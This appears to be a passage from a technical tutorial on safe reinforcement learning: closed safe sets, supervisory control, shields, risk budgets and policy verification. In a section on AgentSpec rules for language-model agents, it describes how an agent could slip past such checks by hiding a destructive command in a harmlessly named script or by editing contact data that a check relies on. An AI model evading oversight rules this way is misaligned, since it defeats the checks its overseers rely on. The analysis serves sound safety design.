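The result depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{S}_s$. If it contains every state except Fallen, the formula gives the one-step rule that lets the robot onto the ice. If it contains only the recoverable states, the formula gives the three pairs from before. Walter and colleagues rule out the first case by assuming that the agent can stay in $\mathcal{S}_s$ forever from every state in it. This leaves much of the problem unsolved, because we still have to find such a set, which is what the deletion procedure does.

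A specified set is easy to use but may not be closed. The rule "never go forward at Edge" keeps the robot safe, but "never go faster than walking pace" probably does not, because the robot can still walk onto the ice. Checking whether a given set is closed is easier than finding the largest closed set, since it takes only one pass through its pairs to see where each can lead. If the set is not closed, the designer can run the deletion procedure on its pairs. This leaves the largest closed set within the original specification, which may be empty.

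Deriving such a set for a continuous system usually involves approximation. Walter and colleagues calculate a region that is certain to contain the next state, and permit an action only if the whole region is safe. This test can reject safe actions, and rejecting too many can be a problem.

For example, suppose a robot must stay between 0 and 10 on a line. At each step it can move up to 1 in either direction, and the wind then pushes it by up to 0.5. Every position is recoverable, because the robot can move farther than the wind can push it. At 9.8 it has to move back by at least 0.3. Now suppose the analysis overestimates the wind's maximum push as 1.2. At 10, even moving back by 1 might not be enough, so the procedure deletes the positions near each end. The next round deletes the positions next to those, and so on until none remain. The analysis then finds no safe action, even though the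 robot can still stay between 0 and 10.

### Supervisory control and viability theory

Two fields outside machine learning developed these ideas. One is *viability theory*, the study of how a system can stay within given limits, and its main figure is the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. He calls the set of recoverable states the *viability kernel*, and Massiani and colleagues take their definition from his work.

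*Supervisory control* is closer to the pond example, because it deals with separate states and events. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham proposed it in the early 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks. They describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce, and divide events into those a supervisor can prevent and those it can't. The designer specifies which sequences are legal, and the supervisor prevents events so that only legal sequences occur. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the response to the proposal ranged from indifference to hostility, with one anonymous reviewer declaring that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

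A legal set of sequences is *controllable* if no unpreventable event can lead out of it. This corresponds to condition 2, with unpreventable events in place of chance. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduces the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set within the legal one. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* finds that set by starting with everything legal and repeatedly removing whatever can lead outside, which is the same idea as the deletion procedure.

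They wanted the largest set because a supervisor that prevents everything it can will often satisfy the specification trivially. Any union of controllable sets is controllable, just as any union of closed permitted sets is closed, so there is always a single least restrictive supervisor.

That stops being true if the supervisor can't see everything that happens, as Wonham and colleagues explain. In the pond example, suppose the robot has no memory and thick fog prevents it from telling Depot and Edge apart. It has two buttons. Button 1 means "wait" at Depot and "forward" at Edge. Button 2 means "walk" at Depot and "back" at Edge. A robot that starts at Depot is safe if we permit only button 1, and also if we permit only button 2. If we permit both, it can walk to Edge by pressing 2 and then fall by pressing 1.

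Neither safe set contains the other, so there is no largest safe set and the designer has to choose between them. The two sets correspond to the earlier policies A and C, and pressing buttons at random is the mixture that fell. Wonham and colleagues add that there is generally no efficient way to construct a supervisor in this setting.

### What the guarantee costs

The designer needs a model of the transitions. For the deletion procedure, the model must include every possible transition, but not the probabilities that the linear programme requires. If going back from Edge has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding the robot onto the ice, and the model omits this, the proof no longer applies. With the slide included, the procedure would delete Edge and permit only waiting at Depot. If waiting could also slide the robot to Edge, the procedure would delete every state-action pair. A later section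 covers methods that learn the transitions from data.

Computation is the other big difficulty. Ramadge and Wonham note in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* that computation time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a work cell with ten machines, each with five states, which has $5^{10}$ combinations, or about 10 million.

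Continuous systems are harder to handle, because engineers usually must divide them into a grid. Heim and Spröwitz used 800 values for the runner's one state variable and 800 for its one action, which gives 640,000 pairs. Two state variables and two actions at the same resolution would give about 410 billion. They report that approximate methods can handle six to ten dimensions for some classes of system.

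The guarantee also doesn't cover a robot that is already on the ice, because that state is outside the closed set. Vaskov and colleagues handle such cases by comparing the agent with a default policy, such as braking to make a collision less severe. One version of their method penalises the agent only for harm that the default policy would have avoided, so the agent isn't penalised for failures it couldn't have prevented.

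A policy that waits at Depot forever satisfies every requirement in this section, and sometimes the permitted set allows no other policy. Ramadge and Wonham describe a machine that is idle, working or broken down. If the designer forbids breakdowns and the supervisor can't prevent a working machine from breaking, the only solution is never to start it.

Researchers have added conditions that rule out dead ends. Ramadge and Wonham want the system to be *nonblocking*, meaning that it can still complete a task from every point it can reach. Roderick and colleagues require that the agent can always return safely to the set of actions it started with, so that it doesn't get stuck on a "safe island", such as a shed whose door locks behind the robot. These conditions ensure that the robot can still do something useful, but a robot that waits at Depot also meets them because it could walk at any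 time, so the designer still needs a reward to make it walk.

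## How is such a set used to train a policy or to check one?

A permitted set keeps a robot safe only if the robot stays within it. One way to ensure this is a *shield*, a component between the agent and the environment that removes or replaces actions outside the set. At the pond, a shield would turn "forward" at Edge into "back". Policy B would then alternate between Depot and Edge as C does, although B itself is unchanged. The other way is to check a trained policy against the set before running it.

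### From a written rule to a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a hot water tank to show how a designer turns a written rule into a shield. The tank holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The energy needed for heating depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance, so the agent must learn when to open the valve. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

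The designer builds the shield in four steps:

1. **Write the rule in temporal logic.** This is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every time step" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next time step". The limits on the water are $\mathsf{G}(\text{level}>0)$ and $\mathsf{G}(\text{level}<100)$. The rule for closing the valve is
$$\mathsf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathsf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big),$$
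so if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula covers opening. Software then converts the formulas into a small machine that remembers how long the valve has been in its current position, up to three seconds. It has six memory states, three for open and three for closed.
2. **Describe the environment coarsely.** This *abstraction* rounds the level down to whole litres, which gives 100 values, and lists how the level can change. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it can leave out the energy use, which doesn't affect safety.
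3. **Combine the two into a game.** The environment chooses any change in level that the abstraction allows, and the controller chooses the valve position. The game has $100\times 6$ states, plus one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the abstraction says is impossible, which makes 602.
4. **Solve the game.** This is the deletion procedure from the previous section, with an opponent in place of chance. The result is the shield's permitted set. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game.

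The finished shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield also doesn't let the valve close when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

A state sometimes has to include some of the past. Under the wear rule, the same water level and action can be allowed or forbidden depending on what the valve did two seconds ago. Once the machine's memory is part of the state, the proof about closed sets applies unchanged.

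The guarantee covers only environments that match the abstraction. If the real tank behaves in a way the abstraction rules out, for example because a pipe bursts, the guarantee no longer holds. In the game, such behaviour counts as a win for the controller, since no controller can prepare for behaviour that its model excludes. The survey adds that a shield can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision", but can't ensure that the vision system recognises the object ahead.

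An abstraction that allows too much has the opposite problem. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every action their shield blocks would risk a violation in *some* environment that fits the abstraction, but the action may be safe in the real one. Near the bottom of the tank, for example, the outflow might stop by chance, but the shield has to block any action that would be unsafe if it continued.

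### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it isn't permitted. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished training, and the policy doesn't need access to the shield's memory.

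When the shield replaces an action, the designer still has to decide what the agent should learn from the result. Suppose the robot chooses "forward" at Edge, the shield makes it go back, and the robot receives a reward. If the learner credits the reward to "forward", it will never learn that going forward differs from going back. This does no harm while the shield is running. If the learner records a penalty for "forward" instead, it will tend to avoid the action, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

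The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield runs the highest-ranked action that is permitted, and the agent can learn about all the rejected ones at once.

The experiments were small. In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received penalties learned worse paths.

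A simulated car that had to drive round a block learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield stopped the agent from breaking two rules about surfacing and did not change its score. In the water tank task, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

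The survey's drone demonstration shows why a shield can speed up learning. One drone has to deliver a package while a second drone gets in its way, and the shield assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never crashed and learned the route in a fraction of the time it took without a shield, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part and the shield handled it. However, according to the survey, a restrictive shield can also stop the agent from finding the best policy.

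### What a shield costs in reward

Under ideal conditions, a shield costs nothing compared with the best policy that never fails. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for what they call a safety filter, which is a shield that works on the original states instead of a finite abstraction. Apart from technical conditions, they assume that:

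- every training episode starts in a recoverable state;
- the transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- the shield is *perfect*, meaning that it leaves every action in the largest closed set alone and replaces every other action with one from that set, always by the same rule.

Then no training episode fails, whatever the learning algorithm does. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems also converges with the shield in place, as long as it still explores enough. If the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward in the shielded environment, then the policy and shield together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

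The main step of the proof is short. Let $Z(s)$ be the actions permitted in state $s$, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the shield runs when the agent chooses $a$. The best achievable value in the shielded environment satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the permitted ones, because each permitted action stays the same and every other action becomes a permitted one. The equation is therefore the same as

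$$V(s)=\max_{a\in Z(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\},$$

which defines the value of the best safe policy. With $\gamma<1$ there is only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal.

The proof requires the *largest* closed set. Suppose the pond robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at Edge. If all three safe pairs are permitted and $\gamma=0.9$, it can earn a discounted total of 4.74 by alternating between Depot and Edge. A shield that permits only waiting at Depot is just as safe, but the robot earns nothing. For a smaller closed set, the same argument shows that training finds the best policy within that set, which may be far worse than the best safe policy.

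Training the agent with the shield on also matters. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy unaware of its shield kept attempting actions that the shield then overrode. Suppose a robot learned to reach the far bank by crossing the ice, without a shield. If someone adds a shield afterwards, the robot keeps walking to Edge and getting sent back, even if there is a road around the pond. Had it trained with the shield, it would have learned that this earns no reward and could have found the road.

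Nobody can compute a perfect shield for most robots. Oh and colleagues put the limit of the standard method at about six continuous state variables. They ran their tests on a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of benchmarks. The car had 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other. In "Goal" it had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in "Circle" it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall.

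They therefore trained a neural network as a *fallback* policy that tries to keep the car safe, and tested two shields based on it. One used a second network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. The other simulated the agent's proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car came to a stop without a collision. A stopped car remains safe because it can stay stopped indefinitely. The second shield therefore uses the closed set with a backup from the previous section, calculated one action at a time.

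The simulating shield had no violations in either task over five training runs. The shield that relied on estimates had some, but fewer than either CPO or a version of soft actor-critic that ended episodes at the first violation, neither of which used a shield. In Goal, both shielded agents matched the final reward of soft actor-critic, which CPO took much longer to reach. In Circle, the agent with the simulating shield did better than all the others.

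The Circle result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. The unshielded agent could have learned the same safe policy, so its lower reward must come from how it learned. A plausible reason is that the reward encourages high speed near a wall, and the shield kept the agent from wasting its training on crashes.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policy. The simulating shield also depends on predicting the car's motion accurately, which is easy when the car is simulated. For a real car, the designer would need a good simulator and a reason to trust it.

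### Shielding with learned dynamics

If the designer has no accurate model, the agent can learn one while a shield limits where it goes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state with a margin of error that grows in situations unlike those in the data.

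The designer has to supply a simple backup controller and a region that the backup is known never to leave. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. Take the agent's proposed action and predict the next state as an ellipsoid, a rounded region meant to contain it with high probability.
2. Predict the following $N-1$ states in the same way, with the backup in control.
3. Run the agent's action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last lies inside the backup's region. Otherwise, run the backup's action.

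The ellipsoids are large in unfamiliar places, so they tend to fail the test and the backup takes over. As data accumulate, the ellipsoids shrink and the shield permits more actions. The agent improves its policy without the shield, on imagined runs inside the learned model, where a fall does no damage.

If each test is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, the chance of a violation in an episode is at most the sum of these probabilities. With $\epsilon_t=10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, an episode is safe with probability at least 90%. Calculating the ellipsoids with a formula makes such small probabilities practical. Confirming a risk below $10^{-4}$ by random simulation would take about 46,000 clean runs at every step, by the same calculation that gave 459 clean examples for an error rate of 1%.

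The guarantee assumes that the model's margins of error are right, which is least likely early in training. Goodall and Belardinelli report that violations occurred then, before the model was well calibrated. By the end of training, the shielded agent's measured safety probability was 1 in all ten tasks. The table compares its reward in four of these tasks with the rewards of DMPS, a shield that has the exact dynamics, and PPO-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier. DMPS also had a safety probability of 1.

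| Task | Learned dynamics | DMPS | PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag's safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 | 0.81 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 0.88 |
| Reach a target past an obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 0 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0 |

Keeping the agent safe lowered its score only a little on the hill, but much more with the pole. The hopping robot has 11 state variables, and there the shield with learned dynamics overrode the agent at every step. The score of 1,000 is exactly the bonus for staying upright, so the robot apparently balanced on the spot and never hopped, much like the pond robot that waited at Depot under a far simpler shield. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small region in which they could verify it.

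### Checking a finished policy

A shield has to run for as long as the agent does, but a policy that already obeys the permitted set doesn't need one. For a finite system, a policy can easily be checked by looking up whether its action is permitted in each state the set covers. The check needs no trial runs and no model of the environment, although computing the set did require a model.

Policy C passes this check at the pond. A and B fail because both would go forward at Edge, even though A never gets there.

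Whether A should fail the check depends on the requirement. If the requirement is to avoid failure from every recoverable state, the check is exact, because Oh and colleagues prove that a policy does this if and only if it obeys the largest closed set in every recoverable state. If the requirement is only to avoid falling on trips that start at Depot, the check is too strict.

With a smaller permitted set, even C can fail. If the set contains only (Depot, wait), C breaks it by walking.

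The local check has a practical advantage when a policy needs correcting. In the earlier tests, changing B's action at Edge changed the visited states and so required a new test. The permitted set stays the same, so an engineer who corrects one entry in a table has to recheck only that entry. (Retraining a neural network can change its actions everywhere, so the engineer would have to repeat the whole check.)

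A tester can also choose the states in advance and use the same ones for every policy, as with a classifier. But a guarantee requires ruling out errors in every covered state, because a low error rate on a fixed set of states doesn't show how often the policy visits the states where it errs.

The alternative is to look for an *invariant* of the particular policy. This is a set of states that contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the policy never leaves. For A, Depot alone is enough. For C, the invariant is Depot and Edge. B has none. There are several ways to find one:

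- **Reachability analysis** starts with the initial states and keeps adding every state that the policy could reach next. For A it stops immediately with Depot. In a continuous system, the analyst has to enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, which may grow until they touch an unsafe state that the policy would never reach.
- **Predicate abstraction** groups states by their answers to yes-or-no questions. If the only question is "is the robot on land?", Depot and Edge belong to the same group. Policy A appears to fail, because someone in that group could step onto the ice. Adding the question "is it at Edge?" separates the two and proves A safe.
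- **$k$-induction** checks that the first $k$ states of every run are safe, and that any $k$ consecutive safe states under the policy lead to another safe one. With "safe" meaning "not Fallen", $k=1$ fails for C because Ice leads to Fallen. It succeeds for $k=2$, because C never steps onto Ice from anywhere else. For A, the sequence Edge, Ice, Fallen rules out $k=2$, but $k=3$ works because A never walks to Edge.

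The table compares these checks at the pond:

| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check, all three safe pairs permitted | fails | fails | passes |
| Local check, only waiting permitted | passes | fails | fails |
| Invariant for the policy, starting from Depot | passes | fails | passes |
| Does it fall from Depot? | no | yes | no |

Finding an invariant gives the right answer for all three policies, but the search has to be repeated whenever the policy changes. The search is also harder when the policy is a neural network. A local check covers every state in the region but involves only a single evaluation of the network. Reachability analysis and $k$-induction require analyzing the network and the environment together over several steps, and each extra step makes the calculation larger.

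Goodall and Belardinelli had to find an invariant for their backup controller, and they chose a linear controller because it is much easier to verify than a neural network. They used reachability analysis for most of their tasks. Even with a linear controller, the region they found for the hopping robot was too small to be useful because the robot has 11 variables.

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can compute shields for finite environments with billions of states, mainly by dropping every feature that doesn't affect safety.

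### Rules for language-model agents

Developers now also write such rules for language-model agents that can run code, send emails or move money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing them. Each rule has a *trigger*, such as an action the agent is about to take, a *check* that decides whether the rule applies, and an *enforcement* that is carried out if it does.

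AgentSpec's example is an assistant that can make bank transfers. The user asks it to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son, but the assistant might pick a colleague with the same name. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and its enforcement is to ask the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action, or ask a language model to reconsider. AgentSpec intercepts the agent's chosen action before it runs, like a post-posed shield.

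Wang and colleagues tested it in three domains:

| Domain | Rules in the main tests | Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that run code | stopped over 90% of unsafe executions | caught 87% of risky code |
| Simulated household robots | prevented all hazardous actions | caught 71% of hazards |
| Self-driving cars | obeyed the law in every test | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

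Checking the rules took only milliseconds. For the household robots, about 96% of the alarms raised by the o1-written rules were correct, but the rules missed many hazards. The software enforces both kinds of rule in the same way, so the difference suggests that writing rules that cover every hazard is harder than enforcing them. o1 is an old model, and a newer one might write better rules.

In the terms of the previous section, these rules are a *specified* set, and nobody has the model needed to check whether it is closed. The agent may therefore cause harm in a way that no rule covers. For example, AgentSpec has a check for destructive commands, such as those that delete files. An agent could write such a command into a script and run the script later under a harmless name. A check of the command line alone would allow both steps.

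The definition of the state is also unclear. Wang and colleagues define it as the language model's interpretation of its latest observation. But the effect of an action depends on much more, including the files on the disk, the agent's access rights, the results of earlier commands and what other people are doing. The rules can use only information that their checks can look up. If every check gives the same result in two situations, the rules must apply in the same way to both, just as the robot in the fog had to press the same button at Depot and Edge.

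The agent may be able to change some of the information that a check looks up. For example, if the assistant can edit the user's contacts, it could mark the wrong Bob as family, by mistake or otherwise, and the transfer would go through without confirmation. To prevent this, the designer needs a second rule about editing contacts, and perhaps a third about whatever else can change them. The designer is then doing the deletion procedure by hand, but has no list of transitions to show when it is finished.

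The option to stop the agent ensures that it always has at least one permitted action. But stopping is a safe fallback only if the situation stays safe afterwards. It is safe to stop before a bank transfer has started, but it may not be safe to stop a car in the fast lane, or a program that has deleted the old copy of a database and not yet written the new one.

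## What if every action carries some risk?

Suppose frost gives every action at the pond, even waiting, a one-in-a-million chance of a fall. The deletion procedure then removes every state, and the largest closed set is empty. A shield based on that set would permit no action, even though waiting at Depot is still far safer than walking onto the ice.

The designer then has to accept a *risk budget*, the largest tolerable probability of reaching an unsafe state at any point in the task. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step, it has a 63% chance of falling within a million steps. If the task never ends, the robot is certain to fall eventually, so it can't meet any budget below 100%.

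The budget must also be achievable. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

Several functions can satisfy this equation, and $\beta$ is the smallest. If $\beta$ at the starting state is above the budget, the designer has to accept more risk or change the task.

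### Two bridges and a budget of 5%

Suppose the robot has to cross two streams. Each stream has a short bridge with a 4% chance of a fall and a long bridge with no chance of one. The designer's budget for the risk of a fall is 5%.

| First stream | Second stream | Chance of a fall | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 7.84% | no |
| short | long | 4% | yes |
| long | short | 4% | yes |
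| long | long | 0 | yes |

The 7.84% is $1-0.96^2$. Three of the four deterministic policies meet the budget, but no permitted set allows exactly those three. A set that allows both "short, then long" and "long, then short" must contain both bridges at each stream. It therefore also allows the robot to take both short bridges, which exceeds the budget.

Combining two closed safe sets always gives another safe set, because neither carries any risk. When every action carries some risk, two choices can each be acceptable on their own but too risky together.

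A designer who still wants a simple list has to decide at which stream to allow the short bridge. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, put a penalty on each action that the list forbids, then search for the list with the lowest penalties that still guarantees the required property. If taking the long bridge adds ten minutes at the first stream and three at the second, the designer might set the penalties to match and forbid the short bridge at the second. The robot then can't use that short bridge even if it took the long bridge at the first stream.

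### Recording the remaining budget

The robot can do better if its state includes how much of the budget remains. It arrives at the first stream with 5%. If it takes the long bridge, it still has 5% at the second stream and may take the short bridge there. If it takes the short bridge and survives, it has

$$\frac{0.05-0.04}{0.96}\approx 1.04\%$$

left. The figure is slightly above 1% because only 96% of runs get that far. Crossing the second short bridge needs 4%, so the robot must take the long one. "Second stream with 5% left" and "second stream with 1.04% left" are now different states, and a permitted set can treat them differently.

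Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a shield for any finite system with known risks. At each step, the agent proposes an action together with a budget $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. If its current budget is $q(s)$, the shield requires

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q(s)\quad\text{and}\quad q(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'.$$

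The left-hand condition stops the agent from creating budget out of nothing. On average, it can't have more after the step than before.

The right-hand condition ensures that the agent keeps enough of its risk budget for later actions. Suppose even the long bridges have a 0.5% chance of a fall, and the total budget is 4.3%. Crossing the first short bridge would use only 4%, but the robot would arrive at the second stream with 0.31%, too little for either bridge. The shield therefore blocks the short bridge at the first stream. With a total budget of 5%, the shield would allow the short bridge, because the robot would arrive at the second stream with 1.04%, enough for the long bridge there.

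Treating unsafe states as absorbing shows why the total risk stays within the designer's budget $p$. The agent starts with $q=p$, and its average budget never rises. The budget is 1 in an unsafe state, because $\beta$ is 1 there, and it is never negative elsewhere. The probability of having failed by any given time is therefore at most the average budget at that time, which is at most $p$.

This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the options the shield allows. Adding the budget to the state therefore restores the main advantage of a closed set, which is that the designer can fix the rule before anyone trains a policy. With a budget of zero, the shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues.

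Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, when the shield uses the exact values of $\beta$, the best policy it allows gets as much reward as any policy that meets the budget, including policies with memory. Memory can matter because the reward is discounted and the risk isn't, so the best policy may have to act differently in the same state depending on how it got there. The budget contains enough information about the past to make this possible.

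The shield also lets the agent choose actions at random. A robot with 1.04% risk left can take the second short bridge 26% of the time, since 26% of 4% is 1.04%. Its total risk is then 5%. Designers who objected to the coin toss in the expected-cost programmes will object to this for the same reason.

### Computing the shield and testing it

To calculate $\beta$, we can start with 1 in every unsafe state and 0 everywhere else, then apply the equation repeatedly. After $i$ rounds, the result is the lowest achievable probability of failing within $i$ steps. This approaches $\beta$ from below, so stopping early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes upper values that approach $\beta$ from above, and they build the shield from those. As the upper values get closer to $\beta$, the best reward within the shield approaches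 the best possible, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the budget.

Unlike the deletion procedure, this calculation requires the transition probabilities, but only for the parts of the system that affect safety. For a version of Pac-Man, the shield accounts for the player and the ghost but not the coins.

The experiments covered six tasks:

| Task | States in the safety model | Risk budget | Steps per episode |
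|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 40 |
| Small grid with bombs | 81 | 5% | 100 |
| Larger grid with bombs | 900 | 5% | 250 |
| Two grids with lava | 400 each | 1% | 600 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

Moves go astray 10% of the time in the bomb grids and 4% of the time in the lava grids. The shielded agent stayed within its budget throughout training and afterwards. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in all the grids, and it clearly outperformed CPO and PPO-Lag in every task. It learned more slowly than PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, especially in the lava grids, where PPO immediately learned to go straight for the goal while the shielded agent had to discover a bridge or a way around.

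The theorem predicts the safety result, because the simulator used the same probabilities as the shield. The reward results are more informative because they show that an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the extra budget variable, at least in tasks of this size.

When the probabilities are unknown, a method has to estimate either them or the risk itself. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the budget in the state but replaces $\beta$ with a neural network's estimate of the lowest achievable expected cost. Its limit on the expected cost therefore loosens as the network's error grows, and the proof that its shield preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

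The kind of budget also matters. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes *Sauté RL*, an earlier use of the idea, which adds the remaining *cost* budget to the state to try to keep every run within the limit. This suits a limit on fuel, where the agent can see how much it has used. But if falling is the only cost, a robot that survives a short bridge has incurred no cost, so its remaining budget doesn't distinguish it from a robot that took the long one.

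### Why limiting the risk of each action is not enough

Many shields compare each action's risk with a threshold instead of keeping a running budget. One version blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a fixed amount. Here, an action's risk is the chance of failure if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible.

With a threshold of 5%, such a shield allows the short bridge at both streams. Each check assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield then lets it take another risk. The permitted sets in earlier sections relied on a similar assumption about later actions, but there the shield enforced it.

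More streams make the problem worse:

| Short bridges in a row | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 33.5% |
| 50 | 87.0% |

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that threshold shields guarantee no particular level of overall safety. Lowering the threshold only slows the accumulation of risk. With a 0.1% risk per step, the total risk over 1,000 steps can still reach 63%.

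The designer could instead give each time step its own allowance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if these allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$, the total risk is also at most $\epsilon$, given a backup policy that meets this limit from the start. But a schedule fixed in advance wastes any allowance the robot doesn't use. If the designer allots 4% to the first stream and 1% to the second, a robot that takes the long bridge over the first still can't take the short one over the second. For a task with no fixed length, the allowances have to shrink. Halving them at every step gives 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which adds up to 5% but never allows a 4% bridge.

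Remembering the past is enough for the two bridges because both choices occur in the same run. Heck and colleagues use an example with two branches to show that it isn't always enough. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two rooms the agent enters. Each room has a fatal action and a harmless one, and the risk budget is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in Room 1 or only in Room 2 meets the budget, but if it takes the fatal action in both rooms, the agent always dies.

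When a run enters Room 1, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in Room 2. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, some policy will exceed the budget. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the budget. So no shield of this kind can enforce the budget without interfering with some acceptable policy, however much history it stores.

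The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring more information from the agent, which has to divide its budget between the two rooms before chance picks one. The agent can assign 100% to Room 1 and 0% to Room 2, or the reverse, because either split averages 50%, but it can't assign 100% to both. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach and proves that, under some conditions, a shield with a budget in its state can closely approximate every policy that meets the requirement. The proof mixes a little of the safest behaviour into the original policy.

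If the agent only submits actions, the shield must assume how it would behave on the other branches. Heck and colleagues tried two assumptions. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those branches, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk. An *optimistic* shield assumes the safest behaviour. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker.

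They also define a *saturated* shield, which stays within the budget but would exceed it if it allowed any other policy. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in Room 1 and another allows it only in Room 2. Nobody has an algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly. Heck and colleagues can use records of past runs to build safe shields that approach saturation as the records grow, but this can take a great many records.

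### Learning how risky a state is

The set of states from which a policy never fails is of little use if every state carries some risk, because it may be empty. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this yes-or-no classification with a probability. Their method, RESPO, is based on the probability $\phi^\pi(s)$ that policy $\pi$ ever reaches an unsafe state from $s$. It satisfies

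$$\phi^\pi(s)=\max\big\{\mathbf 1[s\text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb E\,\phi^\pi(s')\big\},$$

where the average is over the policy's actions and the environment's response. The value is 1 in an unsafe state and the average of the next states' values otherwise.

RESPO trains a network $p(s)$ to estimate this probability for the safest policy, then uses the estimate to balance two goals. It trains the policy to earn a high reward with no violations where $p(s)$ is close to 0, and to reduce the discounted total of violations where $p(s)$ is close to 1. In between, it weights the two goals by $1-p(s)$ and $p(s)$, so in a state with an unavoidable risk of 4%, the first goal gets 96% of the weight.

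RESPO's constraint doesn't let the designer specify how much risk is acceptable. At the two streams, the lowest possible risk is zero because the agent can take the long bridges, so the constraint rules out both short bridges even if the designer would accept a 5% risk.

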